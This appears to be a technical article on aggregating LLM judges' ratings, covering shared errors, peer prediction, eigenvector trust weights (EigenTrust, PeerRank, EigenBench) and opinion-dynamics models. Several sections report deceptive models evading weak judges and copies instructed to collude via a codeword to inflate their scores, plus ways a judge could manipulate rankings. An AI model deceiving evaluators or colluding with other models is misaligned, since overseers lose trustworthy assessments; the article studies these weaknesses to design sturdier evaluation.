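The panel of five shows a more basic limit. With strong enough couplings, the model fits the votes equally well whether the three related judges are right and the other two share errors, or the two are right and the three share errors. This is better than assuming independence, which strongly favours the wrong explanation, but it still doesn't identify the better judges. A few labels would show which explanation is right, since ten items chosen at random would include at least one of the 30 disputed items about 98% of the time. The paper likewise recommends checking the fitted model on a small labelled set.

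### Agreement as evidence of correctness

Agreement among judges is some evidence that they are right. Kohli's nine judges were right on 90.9% of the MNLI items on which they all agreed, and their majority was right on 63.1% of the others. But they were wrong on 29 of the 319 unanimous items, or 9.1%. If they had erred independently, about 0.02% of their unanimous verdicts would have been wrong.

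A single model that gives the same answer many times poses a similar problem. Ding (2026), in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right*, analysed 265,000 answers that 53 participants in a graduate computer science course collected from three sizes of GPT-4.1. Each participant asked a model the same question 50 times. The questions came from GPQA Diamond, which has four options per question, and from AIME, a mathematics competition in which every answer is a whole number from 0 to 999.

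Ding tested whether the most common of the 50 answers was more likely to be correct when more of the answers matched it. The rank correlation between the share of matching answers and correctness was positive in all 12 combinations of model, prompt and benchmark, but only between 0.20 and 0.59. It was generally higher on AIME, where a model is less likely to repeat an answer by accident.

The largest model had the lowest correlation on both benchmarks. On GPQA, it also gave the most consistent answers. At least 40 of its 50 answers matched in 77% of cases, and the shared answer was wrong in 48% of those cases. When the mid-sized model with step-by-step reasoning was this consistent, its shared answer was wrong in 28% of cases. GPT-4.1 is an old model and the participants wrote their own prompts, so these percentages may not apply to current models. In a smaller rerun with a fixed prompt,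 the largest model's answers were again more consistent than the mid-sized model's but no more accurate.

Ding's main results concern a model's agreement with itself, although an exploratory test found GPT and Claude models choosing the same wrong answers more often than expected by chance. *Consensus is Not Verification* (Denisov-Blanch, Kazdan and colleagues, 2026) studied agreement between models more directly. It pooled 125 answers per question from five open models with 4 to 235 billion parameters. It tested a majority vote, weights based on the models' stated confidence, and a rule called "surprisingly popular", which picks the answer that wins more votes than the voters predicted. No rule consistently beat a single answer across the four benchmarks.

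The surprisingly popular rule is meant for cases where a few informed voters know the right answer and expect the majority to get it wrong. On yes-or-no questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level problems, the opposite of the rule's answer would have been right 80% of the time. That benchmark exaggerates the problem because its creators screened out questions that leading models could already answer, which leaves many on which models share a mistake. On the other benchmarks, the reversed rule did about as well as chance, so the rule's answer is not consistently right or wrong across benchmarks.

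Models can agree for reasons other than shared knowledge. Denisov-Blanch and colleagues also showed models strings of random characters and told them to choose A, B, C or D. There was no correct answer, yet some pairs of models agreed well beyond chance, with a kappa of up to 0.35. When judges are unsure, a shared habit such as preferring option B could make them agree for reasons unrelated to the item.

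### Rewarding answers that help predict other answers

Peer prediction also works without labels, but it rewards an answer for being informative about other answers, and not simply for matching them. Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026), in *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, adapted it to language models. Several participants answer a question, and a separate model, called the expert, estimates how likely one participant's answer is before and after reading another's. If s is the participant being scored and t is the one whose answer the expert predicts, then s receives

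log P(A_t | A_s) − log P(A_t).

Suppose the expert gives t's answer a probability of 0.2 before reading s's answer and 0.5 afterwards. Participant s then earns log(0.5 / 0.2) = 0.92. If reading s's answer instead lowers the probability to 0.1, s loses 0.69. The score for s is the sum of these rewards over all participants and experts. In a panel of judges, ratings would replace the answers.

Qiu and colleagues prove that honest reporting is an equilibrium when everyone starts with the same beliefs about how the answers are related. No participant can expect to gain by being the only one to lie, and no other equilibrium gives participants a higher reward. They also prove that the result holds approximately when beliefs differ, as long as there are enough participants and experts drawn from the same population.

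The expert can be much weaker than the models it helps to evaluate. In one experiment, researchers trained an 8-billion-parameter model to give deceptive answers, then retrained it to prefer answers with high peer prediction scores. The retraining restored most of the model's lost accuracy, even though the expert had only 135 million parameters, and worked better than having a 7-billion-parameter judge grade the answers directly. In another test, judges that graded answers directly did worse than guessing at spotting deceptive models 5 to 20 times their size, while peer prediction still worked when the size gap was more than a hundredfold.

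Qiu and colleagues suggest that a weak expert does better because it cannot work out the answer itself and must rely on what the other participant wrote. A helpful answer improves its predictions a lot, and a misleading one does more harm. A stronger expert can reverse the result. In a test of whether the scores tracked correct answers, the correlation was 0.19 with a 0.5-billion-parameter expert but −0.16 with a 7-billion-parameter one. A 7-billion-parameter judge that graded the answers directly reached 0.24.

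Peer prediction can fail when judges share errors, because it gives models a reason to report what they believe, and they may all believe the same wrong thing. In the panel of five, suppose the expert knows how often each combination of votes occurs. Each related judge then scores an average of 0.65 for predicting each of its two relatives and 0.20 for each of the two accurate judges, a total of 1.69. Each accurate judge scores 0.65 for its one partner and 0.20 for each of the three related judges, a total of 1.24. The less accurate judges score higher because each has two relatives to predict rather than one partner.

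Shared errors don't always make the wrong judges look most reliable. If the 70 undisputed items were all good, the related judges would pass everything. Their votes would then predict nothing and earn zero, while the accurate judges would earn 0.61 each. A majority vote would still follow the related judges, so peer prediction can do better when a shared error makes the judges who share it uninformative.

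In the experiments on deception, the results also depended on how many models were deceptive. Qiu and colleagues ran four copies of Llama-3.1-8B and told some of them to deceive. With a 7-billion-parameter expert, a single deceptive copy scored lower than the honest ones, but two or three deceptive copies scored higher. With a 360-million-parameter expert, the honest copies still scored higher when two of the four were deceptive, and the results varied by subject when three were.

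## How do judges' ratings of one another become weights?

Agreement about items can mislead when judges share errors. Mutual evaluation also provides evidence from the judges' ratings of one another, which the trust matrix records. Turning the matrix into weights requires deciding whose trust should count. C gives itself 0.6 of its trust, but that should matter less if the other judges rate C poorly.

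### Counting trust by the weight of whoever gives it

The usual answer is circular: a judge deserves a large weight if judges with large weights trust it. If π_A, π_B and π_C are the three weights, A's weight is the trust that A receives, with each judge's trust multiplied by that judge's own weight:

π_A = 0.6π_A + 0.5π_B + 0.2π_C.

The numbers come from A's column of the trust matrix, W. B and C have similar equations, and together the three make up π = πW, where π is the list of weights. π is called a left eigenvector of W because it stays the same when multiplied by W and stands to the left of W in the equation.

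To find it, we can start with equal weights, put them into the right-hand side, and repeat the calculation with the results.

| Round | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.333 |
| 1 | 0.433 | 0.300 | 0.267 |
| 2 | 0.463 | 0.303 | 0.233 |
| 3 | 0.476 | 0.307 | 0.217 |
| 5 | 0.486 | 0.310 | 0.204 |
| Limit | 0.489 | 0.311 | 0.200 |

The exact limits are 22/45, 14/45 and 9/45. Any other starting weights would lead to the same limits, because trust flows from every judge to every other. If A and B trusted only each other and themselves, and C trusted only itself, the limits would depend on the starting weights.

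Chang and colleagues describe a rotating judgeship that gives the same numbers. The current judge picks its successor at random, in proportion to its trust in each judge. When A is the current judge, it picks itself 60% of the time, B 30% and C 10%. Over a long period, A is the current judge 49% of the time, B 31% and C 20%. The same weights appear when judges repeatedly revise their ratings using a fixed trust matrix.

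With these weights, the combined rating of the example item is 6.91 and the error variance is 0.99. Counting every judge's trust equally, as in the first round, would give an error variance of 1.19, so the circular definition helps. But A alone has an error variance of 1.00, so the panel gains almost nothing from B and C. The best possible weights would reduce the error variance to 0.73. The main problem is C, which has a weight of 0.20 although its accuracy justifies only 0.08.

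The calculation uses neither the ratings of the item nor the ground truth. If C were the most accurate judge and the trust matrix stayed the same, C would still get a weight of 0.20.

### From file sharing to student grades

Sepandar Kamvar, Mario Schlosser and Hector Garcia-Molina published this method as EigenTrust in 2003. They designed it for peer-to-peer networks, where users exchange files with strangers and need to know whom to trust. The basic version repeats the multiplication above until the weights barely change between rounds. The full version also reserves some weight for members trusted from the start. PageRank, the method Google used to rank web pages, is similarly circular, because a page ranks highly if highly ranked pages link to it.

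Walsh (2014), in *The PeerRank Method for Peer Assessment*, applied the idea to students who grade one another's work. Let A_ij be the grade, from 0 to 1, that student j gives student i, and let X_i be student i's current grade. PeerRank starts from the plain averages and repeatedly updates them:

new X_i = (1 − α) X_i + α × (Σ_j X_j A_ij) / (Σ_j X_j).

The fraction is an average weighted by each grader's own grade. If a student with a grade of 0.9 gives an essay 0.8, and a student with a grade of 0.5 gives it 0.4, the weighted average is 0.66, while the unweighted average is 0.60. The number α mainly affects how fast the grades settle. Walsh proves that the final grades are an eigenvector of the grade matrix. The grades don't have to sum to 1, so PeerRank produces a grade for each student and not just a share of influence.

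In one of Walsh's examples, good students give 1 to each other and 0 to bad students, while bad students give 1 to everyone. Walsh says the good students end up with 1 and the bad students with 0, which is true only if the bad students do not outnumber the good ones. With four good students and six bad ones, the formula gives the bad students 1/3. If the six bad students give 1 to each other and 0 to the good students, the bad students end up with 1 and the good students with 0. The circular definition therefore has the same weakness as a majority vote, since a majority whose members approve of one another can take all the weight.

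Walsh also tested an extended version of PeerRank that rewards students for giving grades close to the final ones. The tests used simulated students, usually ten at a time, and assumed that good students are good graders. A student with a true mark of 70 out of 100, for example, had a 70% chance of marking each answer correctly. When the average true mark was above 65, the extended version was typically off by 4 marks or less, while the plain average was mostly off by more than 10.

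Much of this gain probably comes from the reward rather than the weights. Suppose every student has a true mark of 0.7. Marking errors pull the average peer grade down to 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.58, and changing the weights can't fix this because all the graders are equally good. With Walsh's settings, the final grade is halfway between the weighted average and the reward. The reward here is about 0.84, which happens to bring the grade back to about 0.71.

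### Language models as contestants and reviewers

*PRD* (Li, Patel and Du, 2023) brought PeerRank to language models. Five models answered 80 open-ended questions, and models reviewed pairs of the answers. A model's score was its win rate, with each reviewer's verdicts weighted according to the reviewer's own score from the previous round. To turn scores into weights, the method subtracts the lowest score from every score and divides each result by the sum of the results.

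| Model | Weighted win rate | Above the lowest | Weight as reviewer |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.802 | 0.512 | 48.8% |
| Claude | 0.685 | 0.395 | 37.7% |
| Vicuna | 0.376 | 0.086 | 8.2% |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.346 | 0.056 | 5.3% |
| PaLM-2 | 0.290 | 0 | 0% |

The worst contestant always gets a weight of zero, however good a reviewer it is. This makes the weights much more unequal than the win rates. It also makes them depend on which other models take part. Without PaLM-2, GPT-3.5 would come last and get a weight of zero.

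The weighted panel ranked the five models in the same order as human raters. On individual pairs, it agreed with people 67.3% of the time, compared with 64.3% for GPT-4, the best single reviewer. A smaller panel of GPT-4, Claude and GPT-3.5, also weighted by win rate, reached 66.6%, so adding the remaining reviewers made little difference.

Li, Patel and Du take the correct ranking as evidence that better contestants are better reviewers. Their results for single reviewers are evidence against this. Claude was the second-best contestant and had more than a third of the weight, but it agreed with people on 60.7% of pairs, while GPT-3.5, with about a seventh of Claude's weight, agreed on 62.1%.

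### How EigenBench turns comparisons into scores

In EigenBench, by Chang and colleagues, the judge writes a short reflection on each response, then picks the better one or declares a tie. It sees every pair in both orders, and if its two verdicts contradict each other, the result counts as a tie.

The next step is to fit a version of the Bradley–Terry model that allows for ties. Instead of one score per contestant, it has a separate strength s_ij for each model j in the eyes of each judge i:

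s_ij = exp(u_i · v_j).

The list of numbers v_j describes how model j tends to behave, and u_i describes how much judge i cares about each aspect of that behaviour. If we ignore ties, judge i's trust in model j is

T_ij = s_ij / Σ_l s_il.

For example, if judge A's strengths for A, B and C are 6, 3 and 1, its trust in them is 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, as in the first row of the trust matrix. Judge A would prefer A's response to B's with probability 6/9, or 67%.

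Finally, EigenBench calculates the left eigenvector and converts each of the N weights to a scale like the one used in chess:

score = 1500 + 400 log₁₀(N π_j).

A model with an average share of the weight gets 1500. On this scale, A would have 1567, B 1488 and C 1411.

These scores measure how well a model's responses fit a written constitution, in the opinion of all the models, including itself. Kindness has no set of correct answers to check against, so a high score on a constitution about kindness means the panel considers the model kind. Judges can read the same text differently for good reasons. In one test, a single model played 20 historical figures and judged kindness in character. The fitted values of u_i placed the judges on a line from secular figures, such as Richard Feynman, to religious ones, such as Pope Francis.

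A model's rating of itself is a poor predictor of its score. When asked directly how well it met the kindness criteria, Grok 4 gave itself the top mark on every one but came sixth of eight in EigenBench. Claude 4 Sonnet gave itself the lowest marks of the eight and came third.

Since there was no ground truth for kindness, Chang and colleagues compared the models with seven human judges, some of whom wrote the paper. They calculated a row of trust for each judge and measured the distance between rows by adding up the differences. The average distance was 0.313 both between two people and between a person and a model. But the human average includes each person's distance from their own row, which is zero. Leaving out those zeros raises the human average to 0.366, so the models were closer to the people, on average, than the people were to one another. Each person judged only about 50 scenarios,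 so some of the distance between people may be noise.

### Testing the eigenvector against known answers

The method can also run on questions that have an answer key. Chang and colleagues had 15 models answer GPQA's science questions and judge which of two answers was right, without showing them the key. The next table shows the five most accurate models and the least accurate one.

| Model | Accuracy on GPQA | Weight | Rank by weight |
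|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 3 Mini | 84.0% | 0.0737 | 3 |
| Qwen3 235B | 77.5% | 0.0756 | 2 |
| Kimi K2 | 75.8% | 0.0681 | 8 |
| Qwen3 Next 80B | 72.9% | 0.0758 | 1 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 69.8% | 0.0735 | 4 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 30.8% | 0.0481 | 15 |

The weights put 93 of the 105 pairs of models in the right order, which is far better than chance. The model with the highest weight was not the most accurate, and the top two were both Qwen models. These two may have approved of each other's answers because they make similar mistakes, although the experiment does not test this.

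The weights are also nearly equal. An equal share among 15 models would be 0.0667, and GPT-3.5 Turbo has 0.0481 even though it answers most of the questions wrong. So a plain average of the judges' opinions would probably have produced a similar ranking.

*Agents-as-Peers* (Margalit, Avram and colleagues, 2026) uses a plain average. Each of 12 models wrote 35 questions, answered all 420 and scored every model's answers from 1 to 10. In the main version, the judges saw the answers in random order and without names. A model's result is the mean score from its 11 peers, and the results for all 12 models use 55,440 ratings in total.

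To check this against ground truth, the researchers repeated the procedure on TruthfulQA and on GSM8K, a set of mathematical word problems. The correlation between a model's peer score and its accuracy was 0.904 on TruthfulQA and 0.873 on GSM8K. Agreement was weaker on single answers. One author rated answers to the models' own questions, and across the 540 answers compared, those ratings had a correlation of 0.520 with the mean peer score. A score based on hundreds of answers averages out many of the errors that affect each one, so a panel can rank models well and still be unreliable on a particular answer.

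Some judges were much stricter than others, but adjusting for this hardly changed the ranking, which had a rank correlation of 0.979 with the original. Converting the scores into head-to-head results and calculating chess-style ratings changed it more, with a rank correlation of 0.755. Part of that difference may arise because those ratings depend on the order in which the program processes the comparisons.

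### Do good answerers make good judges?

Weighting judges by the quality of their answers assumes that models that answer better also judge better. This is usually true across models of very different strength. *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (2025) compared how accurately Llama, Gemma and Qwen models solved problems with how accurately they judged solutions. The correlation was 0.795 for mathematics, 0.708 for general knowledge and 0.899 for programming.

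Liu, Liu and Cohan (2025), in *On Evaluating LLM Alignment by Evaluating LLMs as Judges*, found an even closer match on open-ended requests. They ranked 15 models by how often GPT-4o preferred each model's responses to those of a fixed opponent, and again by how well each model's verdicts agreed with GPT-4o's. The two rankings had a correlation of 0.971 on Arena-Hard, a set of difficult and mostly technical requests, and 0.839 on the more open-ended AlpacaEval.

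These figures are probably too optimistic. GPT-4o set the standard for both abilities, so a model with similar preferences would score well on both. The researchers also removed every comparison on which GPT-4o changed its verdict when the order of the answers was swapped, which was 51% of the comparisons on Arena-Hard and 58% on AlpacaEval. The correlations were much lower with those comparisons included. A test against human preferences was still encouraging. A score combining the models' judging ability with their results on an instruction-following test had a rank correlation of 0.94 with people's ranking of 23 models, although this does not show how much the judging ability contributed.

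Lin, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Do Before You Judge*, tested 11 judges on 21 tasks and confirmed that better answerers were generally better judges. The judges also did much better on questions they could answer themselves. On MMLU-Pro, Gemini 2.0 Flash had an F1 score of 91 on questions it had answered correctly and 35 on the others. F1 combines the share of answers passed by a judge that are correct with the share of correct answers that it passes.

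A gap like this can appear even if the judge has no ability to judge. A judge that passes every answer would have an F1 score of 95 on easy questions, where 90% of the answers are right, and 46 on hard questions, where 30% are right. A judge tends to answer the easy questions correctly, and so do other models, so its leniency does little harm there. All 11 judges were lenient. Averaged over the tasks, the share of answers they passed was 11 to 22 percentage points higher than the share that was correct.

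Lin and colleagues found only a weak link between answering a question correctly and correctly judging an answer to it, once they accounted for whether the answer under review was right. Having the judge answer the question first and then use its own answer as a reference raised the correlation by 0.35 on average. This method makes a model's test results a better guide to its judging, but it could lead a judge to reject a correct answer because its own was wrong.

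The two kinds of result are compatible. A model that answers 80% of questions correctly is probably a better judge than one that answers 30%, so it makes sense to give it more weight. The link between answering well and judging well is less dependable for deciding which of several strong models deserves the most weight. Claude's poor reviewing in *PRD* is one counterexample, and the Singapore study of programming feedback found no reliable link.

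### What happens without self-ratings

The more a judge trusts itself, the more influence it has. Removing the self-ratings from the trust matrix, rescaling each row to sum to 1, and calculating the eigenvector gives the judges' weights without self-trust. Dividing each of these weights by (1 − self-trust) and rescaling them to sum to 1 gives the original weights. A self-trust of 0.6 multiplies a judge's influence by 2.5 before the final rescaling, and a self-trust of 0.9 multiplies it by 10. If C raised its trust in itself from 0.6 to 0.9 and divided the rest equally between A and B, its influence would rise from 0.20 to 0.50.

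Removing self-ratings prevents this, but in the example it makes the panel less accurate.

| | A | B | C | Rating of this item | Error variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| With self-ratings | 0.49 | 0.31 | 0.20 | 6.91 | 0.99 |
| Without self-ratings | 0.42 | 0.40 | 0.17 | 6.92 | 1.10 |
| Best weights | 0.73 | 0.18 | 0.08 | 6.43 | 0.73 |

Removing the self-ratings reduces C's influence, as intended, but it reduces A's by the same proportion, because both give themselves 0.6 even though only A's confidence is justified. B, which gives itself the lowest rating, gains the most influence, although its error variance is four times A's. The combined rating is now less accurate than A's alone.

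*PRD* reports a similar result with real models: setting each reviewer's weight for its own answers to zero worsened performance. Margalit and colleagues argue for leaving self-ratings out. On TruthfulQA, models' scores for themselves correlated at 0.538 with their accuracy, compared with 0.904 for peer scores. This comparison favours the peers, because each peer score averages 11 judges and each self-score comes from one. Self-scores are also hard to compare across models, because each one reflects how strict that model is.

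In *Fortytwo* (2025), Larin, Naumenko and colleagues describe their company's network of models, which excludes self-comparisons and gives each model a reputation that moves towards its recent accuracy. They report that the network answered 85.9% of the questions in GPQA Diamond correctly, compared with 68.7% for a majority vote of the same models. The network also ranks pairs of answers and has its judges explain their choices, so the result doesn't show how much the reputations helped.

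### When judges rate strategically

Even without self-ratings, a model can raise its rank by scoring its rivals lower. Suppose a panel ranks models by the mean of their peers' scores. A receives 8 and 7, for a mean of 7.5. B receives 9 from A and 7 from C, for a mean of 8. If A lowers its score for B to 6, B's mean drops to 6.5 and A, still at 7.5, moves ahead of B.

With eigenvector weights, a judge can also raise its own influence by giving more trust to judges that trust it. In the example without self-ratings, B gives A a larger share of its trust than C does. If A gives all its trust to B and none to C, A's influence rises from 0.42 to 0.44. Walsh acknowledges that PeerRank has the same problem, since the grades students give can affect the grades they receive.

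The models in these studies had no evident reason to do this, but developers might train future models to do well on such rankings. Chang and colleagues tested a simple form of collusion by telling copies of GPT-4.1 Mini to include the word "plebeian" in their responses and to prefer responses that contained it. They added one to five of these copies to a panel of three ordinary versions of the same model. The copies' scores rose quickly as their number grew, while the scores of the three ordinary versions changed little relative to one another. The copies did not always prefer responses containing the word, and Chang and colleagues expect that copies that followed the instructions more consistently would take over the ranking once they were a majority.

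A rule is impartial if no judge can affect its own standing through its report. In *Sum of Us*, Alon, Fischer and colleagues (2009) studied how a group can choose some of its own members without giving anyone a reason to vote dishonestly. Margalit and colleagues suggest that AI panels may need impartial rules, including ones that divide the judges into groups.

For example, a developer who wants the best two of 12 models could divide them at random into two groups of six. Each group rates only the other, and the top model in each group wins. A model's ratings then have no effect on which model wins its own group. But each model receives ratings from six peers instead of 11. There is also a 5 in 11 chance that the best two models are in the same group, in which case one of them loses even if every rating is perfect.

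Setting weights, rather than picking winners, allows a simpler impartial rule. Each of the three judges controls a third of the total weight and divides it between the other two in proportion to how much it trusts each. A then gets 0.44, B 0.42 and C 0.14. No judge can change its own weight, because all of it comes from the others. The error variance is 1.07, slightly lower than the 1.10 from the eigenvector without self-ratings.

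This rule gives up the circular definition, so an unreliable judge has as much influence on the weights as a reliable one. That does little harm here, because C happens to divide its third equally between A and B. The rule also doesn't prevent collusion. If B and C agreed to give each other their entire thirds, A would have no weight.

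## What happens when some judges refuse to revise their ratings?

The eigenvector weights also predict where the ratings end up if each judge repeatedly revises its rating towards those of the judges it trusts. The prediction holds only while every judge keeps revising. If C alone stops, A and B gradually adopt C's rating, even though each places only a tenth of its trust in C.

### DeGroot's model of repeated averaging

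The statistician Morris DeGroot published the standard model of this process in 1974. In each round, every judge replaces its rating with a weighted average of all the current ratings, using its row of the trust matrix W as the weights. If x(t) is the list of ratings after t rounds, then

x(t + 1) = W x(t).

The example panel moves as follows:

| Round | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 6.00 | 7.00 | 9.00 |
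| 1 | 6.60 | 6.70 | 8.00 |
| 2 | 6.77 | 6.78 | 7.46 |
| 3 | 6.84 | 6.84 | 7.19 |
| 5 | 6.89 | 6.89 | 6.98 |
| Limit | 6.91 | 6.91 | 6.91 |

Mossel and Tamuz (2014), in *Opinion Exchange Dynamics*, explain the limit with a random walk, which works like the rotating judgeship in EigenBench. Imagine that A starts with a token and that each holder passes it on at random, in proportion to its trust. A's rating after t rounds equals the average starting rating of the judges who might hold the token after t moves. In the long run it no longer matters who had the token first, and the judges' shares of the time are the eigenvector weights, 22/45, 14/45 and 9/45. Every judge therefore ends at

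(22 × 6 + 14 × 7 + 9 × 9) / 45 = 6.91.

The group reaches a trust-weighted average, which may not be the best judge's view. Mossel and Tamuz prove that equal influence is best when everyone's starting opinion is equally good. *Wisdom of Crowds Effects under Antagonistic Interactions and Correlated Opinions* (2025) considers the more general case where these opinions have different variances, as in the example.

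Repeated averaging does not always produce agreement. Proskurnikov and Tempo (2017), in *A Tutorial on Modeling and Analysis of Dynamic Social Networks. Part I*, call a member of a network a root if its opinion can influence every other member, directly or through others. Judges can be certain to agree from any starting ratings only if at least one of them is a root. If A and B stopped trusting C, and C trusted only itself, the panel would have no root. C would stay at 9, and A and B would settle at 6.38 if they kept dividing their trust between themselves in the same proportions.

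The ratings must also not cycle. If two judges start with ratings of 6 and 7 and each trusts only the other, they will swap ratings forever. When every judge's rating can influence every other judge, directly or through other judges, one judge with some trust in its own rating is enough to prevent this.

### Are rational judges obliged to average?

DeGroot's equation describes what happens if judges average their ratings. The philosophers Keith Lehrer and Carl Wagner argued in *Rational Consensus in Science and Society* (1981) that rational people who disagree about a number should do this.

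Suppose that B gives half of its trust to A, but keeps its rating of 7 after seeing A's 6. Keeping the 7 is mathematically the same as averaging with a weight of 1 on B and 0 on everyone else, which contradicts the trust B gave A. To be consistent, B has to revise its rating. After every judge has revised, they still disagree and still trust one another, so the same argument applies to each new round until they agree. Lehrer concluded in 1976 that experts who go on disagreeing must have failed to share all their information, failed to grasp the mathematics or become dogmatic.

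Critics have asked what the weights mean. Lehrer and Wagner describe a weight as the share of a vote that one person grants another out of respect, but they give no general method for deriving it from the other person's record. Without one, it is hard to justify this formula over others. For example, A's row of trust gives 6.60 with an ordinary weighted average and 6.54 with a geometric one, which raises each rating to the power of its weight and multiplies the results. Loewer and Laddaga similarly objected in 1985 that respecting other people's views does not commit anyone to this way of taking them into account.

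The weights would have a clear meaning if they came from the judges' error variances. But judges with the same information would then all use the same row of weights, 0.73, 0.18 and 0.08, and would agree after one round. Further rounds, which are the distinctive part of the theory, would change nothing.

*Inducing Honest Reporting Without Observing Outcomes* (Carvalho, Dimitrov and Larson, 2013) considers it a drawback that DeGroot's method requires experts to state their weights, and proposes an alternative in which each expert automatically gives more weight to opinions closer to its own. In the paper's experiments on peer review, the resulting consensus was consistently more accurate than the average review. Such a rule would reduce A's trust in C on the example item. However, it is vulnerable to shared errors, because it would also lead judges with the same misconception to trust one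 another more.

The case for repeating the average is weaker than the case for averaging once. In the second round, A sees that B has moved from 7 to 6.7, but B moved only because it had seen the ratings of A and C, which A has also seen. Averaging again counts the same evidence twice. The cost shows up in the example:

| Rounds of averaging | Error variance of A | Error variance of B | Error variance of C |
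|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 4.00 | 9.00 |
| 1 | 0.81 | 0.98 | 3.44 |
| 2 | 0.89 | 0.91 | 1.83 |
| Limit | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.99 |

Judge A does best if it revises its ratings once and then stops. Judge C, which starts with far too much trust in itself, keeps improving as long as the others keep sharing their ratings.

Lehrer and Wagner offer another interpretation, in which each round uses a different kind of expertise. The first uses each judge's skill at rating items, the second its skill at recognising good raters, the third its skill at recognising those who recognise good raters, and so on. This avoids double counting, but hardly anyone could estimate these skills beyond the second step. Using the same matrix throughout assumes that a judge deserves the same trust at every level. Even the first step is doubtful for people, since research that Cooke reviewed in *Experts in Uncertainty*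 (1991) mostly found no positive correlation between how expert people seemed and how well they performed.

These objections are weaker when the question is not factual. When friends choose a restaurant, the weights can represent how much they care about one another's wishes, and someone who still wants Thai food after several rounds has shown how strong that wish is. Repeated averaging may therefore be better suited to a panel deciding what counts as kind than to one checking a proof.

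### Holding on to the first rating

DeGroot's model cannot represent a judge that listens but keeps returning to its original view. Friedkin and Johnsen (1990), in *Social influence and opinions*, proposed a model that can. They reasoned that whatever gave people their first opinions continues to affect them during the discussion. Sociologists had used separate theories for conformity and for lasting conflict, and Friedkin and Johnsen showed that one process can produce both. DeGroot's model, like the earlier ones of French (1956) and Harary (1959), is the limiting case of theirs in which the influence of the first opinion vanishes.

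Their paper uses the same strength of attachment for everyone, while later versions give each member its own:

x(t + 1) = (I − S) W x(t) + S x(0).

S is a table with the judges' stubbornness on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere, and I is the identity matrix, which has ones on its diagonal. If B has a stubbornness of 0.5, its rating after the first round is the average of the rating DeGroot's model gives and its starting rating: 0.5 × 6.7 + 0.5 × 7 = 6.85.

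Stubbornness applies to the rating B gave before it saw any others, so that rating keeps influencing B in every round. B's self-trust of 0.4 applies instead to its current rating, which after one round already includes the other judges' opinions.

The ratings settle if every judge is at least slightly stubborn or takes in, directly or through others, the rating of a judge that is, according to *On final opinions of the Friedkin-Johnsen model over random graphs* (2024). The final ratings are then

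x(∞) = (I − (I − S)W)⁻¹ S x(0).

Each row of the matrix in front of x(0) sums to 1 and gives the weight of each starting rating in one judge's final rating. *Novel Multidimensional Models of Opinion Dynamics in Social Networks* (2015) calls a judge oblivious if it is not stubborn and no stubborn judge influences it. The formula fails when the panel contains oblivious judges, who form a group that follows DeGroot's model and is not influenced by the other judges.

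The table shows the results of applying both models to the example with the same trust matrix. The error variances are calculated assuming that the judges are unbiased, err independently and behave the same way on every item.

| Who holds on | Final ratings of A, B, C | Error variances of A, B, C |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 6.91, 6.91, 6.91 | 0.99, 0.99, 0.99 |
| C never revises | 9.00, 9.00, 9.00 | 9.00, 9.00, 9.00 |
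| A never revises | 6.00, 6.00, 6.00 | 1.00, 1.00, 1.00 |
| A and C never revise | 6.00, 6.50, 9.00 | 1.00, 0.94, 9.00 |
| C never revises, A and B have stubbornness 0.5 | 6.42, 6.94, 9.00 | 0.74, 1.93, 9.00 |

### When one judge never revises

If C never revises, the token from the random walk can reach C but never leave. In each round, A and B have a 10% chance of passing it to C, so the chance that C has it after t rounds is 1 − 0.9ᵗ. That is also C's share of A's and B's ratings, which is 27% after three rounds, 65% after ten and 88% after twenty.

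The gap between A and B's ratings and C's 9 shrinks by about 10% each round. A and B are both at 7.09 after three rounds, and they come within 0.1 of C only after 32 rounds. Stopping the discussion after a few rounds therefore prevents most of the damage.

Lower trust in C would only delay the outcome. If A and B each gave C a hundredth of their trust instead of a tenth, their distance from C's rating would shrink by 1% a round, and they would still end at 9. They would avoid this only if neither gave C any trust.

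Abrahamsson, Danev and Larsson (2019), in *Opinion Dynamics with Random Actions and a Stubborn Agent*, prove that a single stubborn member can bring a group to consensus under weaker conditions than earlier work had assumed. They extend the result to a model in which each member's opinion is a random yes or no, and everyone still converges to the stubborn member's opinion. Limiting judges to pass or fail ratings would therefore not necessarily prevent a stubborn judge from determining the panel's ratings.

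If A is the judge that never revises, the same mechanism helps the panel, and every judge ends at 6. The ratings also converge faster, with B and C both within 0.1 of A after nine rounds, because B gives A half of its trust and C gives A a fifth. The final rating depends only on which judge refuses to revise, and trust determines how fast the others reach it.

C's refusal increases the consensus's error far more than A's does. The error variance is 0.99 when no judge refuses, 1.00 when A refuses, and 9.00 when C refuses.

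Even a slightly stubborn judge can have this effect. If C has a stubbornness of 0.01 and the others have none, C's starting rating is the only one that re-enters the calculation each round, so all the ratings eventually converge to 9. But their distance from 9 shrinks by only about 0.2% a round, so C's stubbornness would hardly matter in a discussion of realistic length.

### When several judges hold on

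If neither A nor C revises, B is caught between them. Its final rating must equal its own weighted average of the three:

x = 0.5 × 6 + 0.4x + 0.1 × 9,

which gives x = 6.5. The disagreement then lasts however long the judges talk. B's starting rating of 7 no longer has any effect, and its final rating is five parts A to one part C.

This mixture has an error variance of 0.94, so B, the only judge that revises its ratings, ends up more accurate than A or C. But the developer still has to combine three different ratings. Their mean is 7.17 and has an error variance of 1.73. B's final rating is between A's and C's on every item, so the median is always B's rating and is a much better choice than the mean in this case.

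In the last row of the table, C never revises but A and B each have a stubbornness of 0.5. Their final ratings solve two equations:

A = 0.5 × (0.6A + 0.3B + 0.1 × 9) + 0.5 × 6

B = 0.5 × (0.5A + 0.4B + 0.1 × 9) + 0.5 × 7.

The solution is 6.42 for A and 6.94 for B. C now supplies one eleventh of each rating instead of all of it, because A and B keep bringing back their own first ratings. Even a little stubbornness gives considerable protection. If A and B both have stubbornness θ, C's share of their ratings is

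0.1(1 − θ) / (0.1 + 0.9θ),

which drops from 100% at θ = 0 to 47% at θ = 0.1 and 29% at θ = 0.2.

Stubbornness benefits a reliable judge, while a less reliable one usually does better to defer. When A and B are equally stubborn, A's error variance is 0.74, close to the best possible 0.73, because A keeps most of its own rating and gives the others a little weight. B's error variance is 1.93, about twice what it was when B deferred to A and C.

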